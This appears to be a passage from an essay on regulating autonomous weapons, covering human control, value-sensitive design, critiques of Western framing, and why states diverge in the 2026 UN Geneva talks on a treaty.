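Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, blame the slow progress of the UN talks on the lack of a shared technical language. They suggest borrowing one from cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines divide work. Engineers list the functions a task requires and allocate each to a person or a machine. The person or machine that performs a function has authority over it, and whoever must account for the outcome has responsibility. A mismatch arises when one party has the authority and another has the responsibility. In an airliner, for example, the crew remain responsible for safety while the autopilot makes many of the important adjustments.

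An invented allocation for the village road shows how the method works. Suppose the army holds the commander responsible for everything the drone does.

| Function | Who performs it | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the road and the hour | Commander | Commander |
| Set the value weight $k$ | Defence ministry | Commander |
| Classify the person | Software | Commander |
| Fire | Software | Commander |
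| Call off the attack | Nobody, because of jamming | Commander |

Four of the five rows are mismatches. The army can fix the second by making a named ministry official accountable for $k$. It cannot fix the third or fourth by making the software accountable, since nobody can punish software. In those two rows, a person must either take over the function or accept responsibility for a choice they did not make.

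Counting mismatches has limits, because an army could remove the one in the fourth row by giving the commander a button and only two seconds to press it. Canellas and Haga's other proposed measures, such as workload and whether the machine interrupts people at bad moments, would partly catch this. When they wrote, they knew of no computer simulations of how people and autonomous weapons work together.

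Canellas and Haga used the method to compare two proposed definitions of meaningful human control with the Pentagon's three classes of weapon. Either definition would make all three classes illegal, because it requires a person to control the engagement of targets and the Pentagon's classes leave this to the weapon. They also warn that vague rules are open to abuse. If a treaty requires "sufficient time for deliberation", one manufacturer may allow a minute and another two seconds. Riebe and colleagues object that Canellas and Haga take the definitions as given and neglect the design of software and interfaces.

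### How much an operator adds

A person who approves each attack can refuse for reasons that no programmer wrote down, such as pity for the person targeted or a sense that something looks wrong. This is the best argument for human control as a way to include diverse values, but it depends on the operator actually judging each case.

In the earlier calculation, the drone flagged 475 fighters and 190 civilians among 10,000 people on the road. Suppose an operator examines every image, recognises half of the civilians and wrongly spares a tenth of the fighters. The drone then kills 95 civilians and about 428 fighters. If the operator has grown used to trusting the software and approves everything, all 190 civilians die. The United States made a similar point to the UN experts in 2018, noting that an operator might only be "reflexively pressing a button".

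Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposes "meaningful human certification" of weapons before they are used, because she thinks people decide badly under the time pressure of an attack. But a certifier cannot feel pity for a particular person who might be attacked later. Certification may well reduce mistakes, but it moves the choice of values back to a review board.

Supervision is already weak in some older weapons. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems and found obstacles to all three things they thought human control required: setting the weapon's parameters, defining where it operates, and supervising it well enough to notice a malfunction.

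Operators' values also aren't especially diverse, since operators come from the army that owns the drone. The army could recruit people who know the region and can tell a greeting from a plea for mercy. They would make better guesses about the farmer, but they would still follow its orders.

### Is human control a Western idea?

Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS* that nobody can say what makes human control meaningful without first assuming what a human being is and whose knowledge counts. He objects that the debate about control starts after these assumptions have been made. He thinks the literature assumes a rational individual with rights, modelled on a white Western man, and gives authority to people with military, legal or technical training. The people most likely to live under these weapons then have no say in what control should mean. He finds this view of the individual among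 both supporters and opponents of the weapons.

Williams's complaint about missing evidence is strong. He could find no interest in how people who had lived under armed drones think about control. He would ask them which tasks might suit autonomous weapons, what standards they would set, and how much military advantage they would give up for more control. Researchers could put these questions to people in Pakistan or Yemen. Verdiesen and colleagues instead surveyed Dutch defence staff and online workers, and Williams criticises their surveys for drawing on Western theories and experts.

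It is harder to show that the concept itself serves the West. In the 2018 documents that Riebe and colleagues studied, the states that supported meaningful human control included Pakistan and Brazil, while the United States, Estonia and Finland found it too vague or questioned its value. "Meaningful human control" was also the preferred phrase at a Vienna conference with participants from over 140 countries, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. If the idea mainly protected Western power, one would expect the United States to support it more strongly than Pakistan.

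Williams concedes that non-Western governments argue in the same terms. Sri Lanka, Cuba and South Africa all appealed to humanitarian law, as did Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. He takes this as a sign that the debate is narrow. Non-Western diplomats do have a reason to use legal language if they want to be heard in Geneva. But if Western and non-Western agreement both count as evidence of Western dominance, it is hard to see what would count against it. These governments may also believe what they say about treaties they have signed.

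As an alternative, Williams draws on Daoist, Confucian and Andean thought and on Advaita, a school of Hindu philosophy. From these he takes the idea that people exist through their relationships with others, so responsibility cannot rest with one individual alone. He only sketches this idea, but it could make a practical difference. Most proposals make commanders answer to their own superiors and courts. A relational rule might also require the army to meet the farmer's family, admit the mistake and hear what they want done about it. An army could do that without changing the drone's software.

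The traditions he chooses don't fit his argument well, though. He names Pakistan, Afghanistan, Somalia, Libya, Iraq, Syria and Yemen as places where drones became central to American practice, and all seven are mostly Muslim. Asking a Daoist philosopher to speak for Yemeni farmers would repeat the mistake he criticizes. His other recommendation, fieldwork led by the affected communities, is much better.

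### Value-sensitive design, step by step

Value-sensitive design includes other people's values before a weapon is built. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed the method and define values broadly, as what people consider important in life. Cummings used it in a study of the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. Steven Umbrello, who co-wrote *The Future of War*, has applied it to AI, and the philosopher Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken has written a primer on using it for autonomous weapons.

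The method has conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as they learn more. For the village-road drone, a design team could proceed like this:

1. List everyone the drone affects, including operators, the troops it protects, farmers, families in nearby houses and enemy soldiers who may want to surrender. Work out what each group is likely to value and where those values conflict.
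2. Ask them. Interviews might reveal that farmers carry long tools at dawn, that armed guards attend weddings, or that people would rather hear a warning in their own language than see a drone fly low.
3. Turn the answers into requirements that engineers can test. If people must be able to farm without being shot, the drone might have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 2,000 people carrying local tools.
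4. Show the people consulted a prototype or a simulation, find out what the team misunderstood, and change the design.

This differs from programming the villagers' values into the drone. The result could be a loudspeaker, a shorter flight time or a ban on using the drone during harvest, none of which requires the software to reason about ethics. The team would also learn facts that are useful under any ethical theory, such as when farmers carry spades.

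The method does not settle conflicts by itself. Troops may want the drone to fire at anyone who looks suspicious, while villagers may want no drone at all. A team paid to build a drone will find it easier to add a loudspeaker than to conclude that the army should cancel the project. So the people consulted need to know at the start whether they can reject the weapon or only improve it.

### Taking part in a secret project

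An army can hardly hold such interviews in enemy territory, and anything it reveals about a classified drone may reach the enemy. But a design team could interview refugees from the region, people who lived through earlier drone campaigns, or doctors and aid workers who treated the wounded. The team could ask about daily life without revealing anything about the software. Refugees are a biased sample because they left, and some may want the other side to lose, but their knowledge of farming and greetings would still be useful.

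Some requirements can also be public even when the software is secret. If the army published the rule that the drone must not attack within an hour's walk of a working clinic, the enemy would learn something, but patients would also learn where they are safe. The error rates and the value of $k$ are harder to publish. An independent panel with security clearance could inspect them, and it would need the power to stop the project. Otherwise the army could hold a sincere consultation, ignore the results, and advertise the drone as a product of participatory design.

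Even a good panel leaves out enemy soldiers. The design team could interview former prisoners of war about how people actually surrender, but it is unlikely to get much help from soldiers who are still fighting.

### The values in states' statements

Riebe and colleagues used the conceptual part of value-sensitive design to study the UN talks. They collected 43 documents around the two expert meetings of April and August 2018. Just over half were working papers and statements by states. The rest included the meetings' summary report, papers from campaigners and the Red Cross, American policy documents and eight press items. The researchers labelled passages by theme and used software to find words that often occurred together.

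They identified 23 values. The most frequent were time (77 passages), predictability (74) and reliability (70). About twenty passages concerned human intervention, and seven concerned cultural issues. Only 3.23% of the 1,176 passages about how people and weapons relate referred explicitly to meaningful human control, although another 21% were about control in general.

The top ranking for time is suspicious, because the label also covered phrases such as "in the meantime". The sample also deliberately favours powerful countries, since Riebe and colleagues chose statements partly to reflect who dominated the talks. They also found Western statements easier to get. The seven passages on culture suggest that it was a marginal subject in the documents most likely to influence the outcome of the talks, but given this sample, they cannot show that the world's governments don't care about it. Riebe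 and colleagues treat the frequencies as indications rather than exact measurements, and say that having several people label the same texts could make the findings more robust.

They also looked at which values support human control. Predictability, reliability, accountability, explainability and the chance to intervene seemed to, while precision and efficiency were more ambiguous. A precise missile can hit exactly the person its software selected even if that person is a civilian. They recommend that the weapon never fire automatically once it has identified a target, and suggest an interface that makes the operator answer yes or no. This helps only if operators don't approve everything.

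Their study maps what governments and organisations wrote. It leaves out the empirical part of value-sensitive design, which means asking people, so it cannot show whether Pakistani villagers agree with Pakistan's diplomats.

### Who has a say in Geneva

The UN talks give a formal voice to governments that weapons companies would not consult. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the current expert group in 2016. Bode and Huelss (2017) report that budget problems postponed its first meeting twice. Bode later studied how countries of the Global South, roughly Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, have tried to change the norms on autonomous weapons.

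Those countries have also organised outside Geneva. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September, and West African states followed in Freetown in April 2024.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status, before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

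Diplomats told the Greek news site InfoCom (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. They settled on a two-year mandate under which the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

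The different results have a lot to do with the voting rules. The convention decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so a new prohibition needs everyone's agreement. Even if each state had a 99% chance of accepting a rule, independently of the others, all of them would accept it with a probability of only

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28.$$

If an engineer programs a drone with every tradition's prohibitions, the strictest tradition limits what it may do. In the Geneva treaty talks, any state can block a rule, so the most permissive state sets the limit. A small country has the same power to block as Russia, but that power is little use to a country that wants more rules.

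Some observers therefore suggest negotiating outside the convention. Willing states did this for the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor Russia joined either. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could be strict, but it would not bind Russia, which makes the V2U.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

A treaty has a large advantage over encoding values because its supporters do not need to agree on why they support it. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. A strict Theravada Buddhist could support this because all killing is wrong, Majid because a robot has no intention, and a follower of Thaddeus Metz because the man on the road has threatened nobody. They would disagree badly about the value of $k$, but the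 rule doesn't require one to keep the drone on the village road from firing at anyone.

A treaty is therefore a better way to include diverse values than a settings menu, at least for rules as simple as this one. It also gives everyone the same protection, as the argument for a legal minimum requires. Its weakness is that governments negotiate it, so a villager whose government ignores her has no more influence over the talks in Geneva than she would have over the drone's designers.

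### Do states follow traditions or interests?

DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* finds that states' definitions of autonomy in the 2017 UN talks reflected their technology and strategy as well as their ethical views. The talks were therefore only partly an exchange between cultures. To the extent that countries' positions come from military interests, adding more countries would mostly add more interests. One way to separate these influences is to compare countries that share an ethical tradition but have different interests.

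The United States and New Zealand have similar legal and religious histories, but New Zealand co-sponsored the treaty proposal and the United States opposed it. Military power, rather than tradition, explains this difference, because New Zealand has no large arms industry to protect. More generally, the 2021 article *Stepping back from the brink* attributes the difficulty of regulating autonomous weapons partly to the military value of autonomy, which states are reluctant to give up.

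The opponents' positions also suggest that states follow their interests more than their traditions. The United States, Russia and Israel do not share a religion or a political system, but all three have advanced weapons to protect. Estonia and Finland, which were sceptical about meaningful human control in 2018, both border Russia and have since left the landmine treaty. Pakistan has called for a ban and has experienced American drone strikes. Majid's Islamic argument would also support a ban, so we cannot tell from Pakistan's case alone whether tradition or interest explains its position.

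Two cases fit less neatly. Six of the seven countries behind the treaty proposal have long Catholic histories, and the Pope supports binding rules, so religion may have had some effect. But France also has a Catholic history, and its 2016 definition covered no existing weapon. The second case is Ukraine, which relies on autonomy in drones as much as almost any country. Yet the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) lists it among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol. Ukraine may expect to gain more from limits on Russian drones than it would lose, or it may want to stay close to allies that favour a treaty.

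Public opinion also suggests that people's values do not explain their governments' positions. Around the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. About three in five opposed using autonomous weapons in war, and about one in five supported it. Majorities were opposed in the United States, Russia and Israel, whose governments later opposed binding rules.

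These answers may change easily. Williams cites American research in which opposition in principle fell when people considered a war against an enemy that used such weapons. Many Russians and Americans might change their answer in the same situation. But that change too would be a response to danger, and we would learn little from it about their religion or philosophy.

On this evidence, interests explain the main division better than ethical traditions do. Most of the treaty's supporters do not have the weapons it would ban, so they would give up little. Traditions may still affect how strongly a government pushes its position, or which arguments its diplomats find convincing. Diplomats' statements are poor evidence of this, because a diplomat can quote the Geneva Conventions whether the motive is military or religious.
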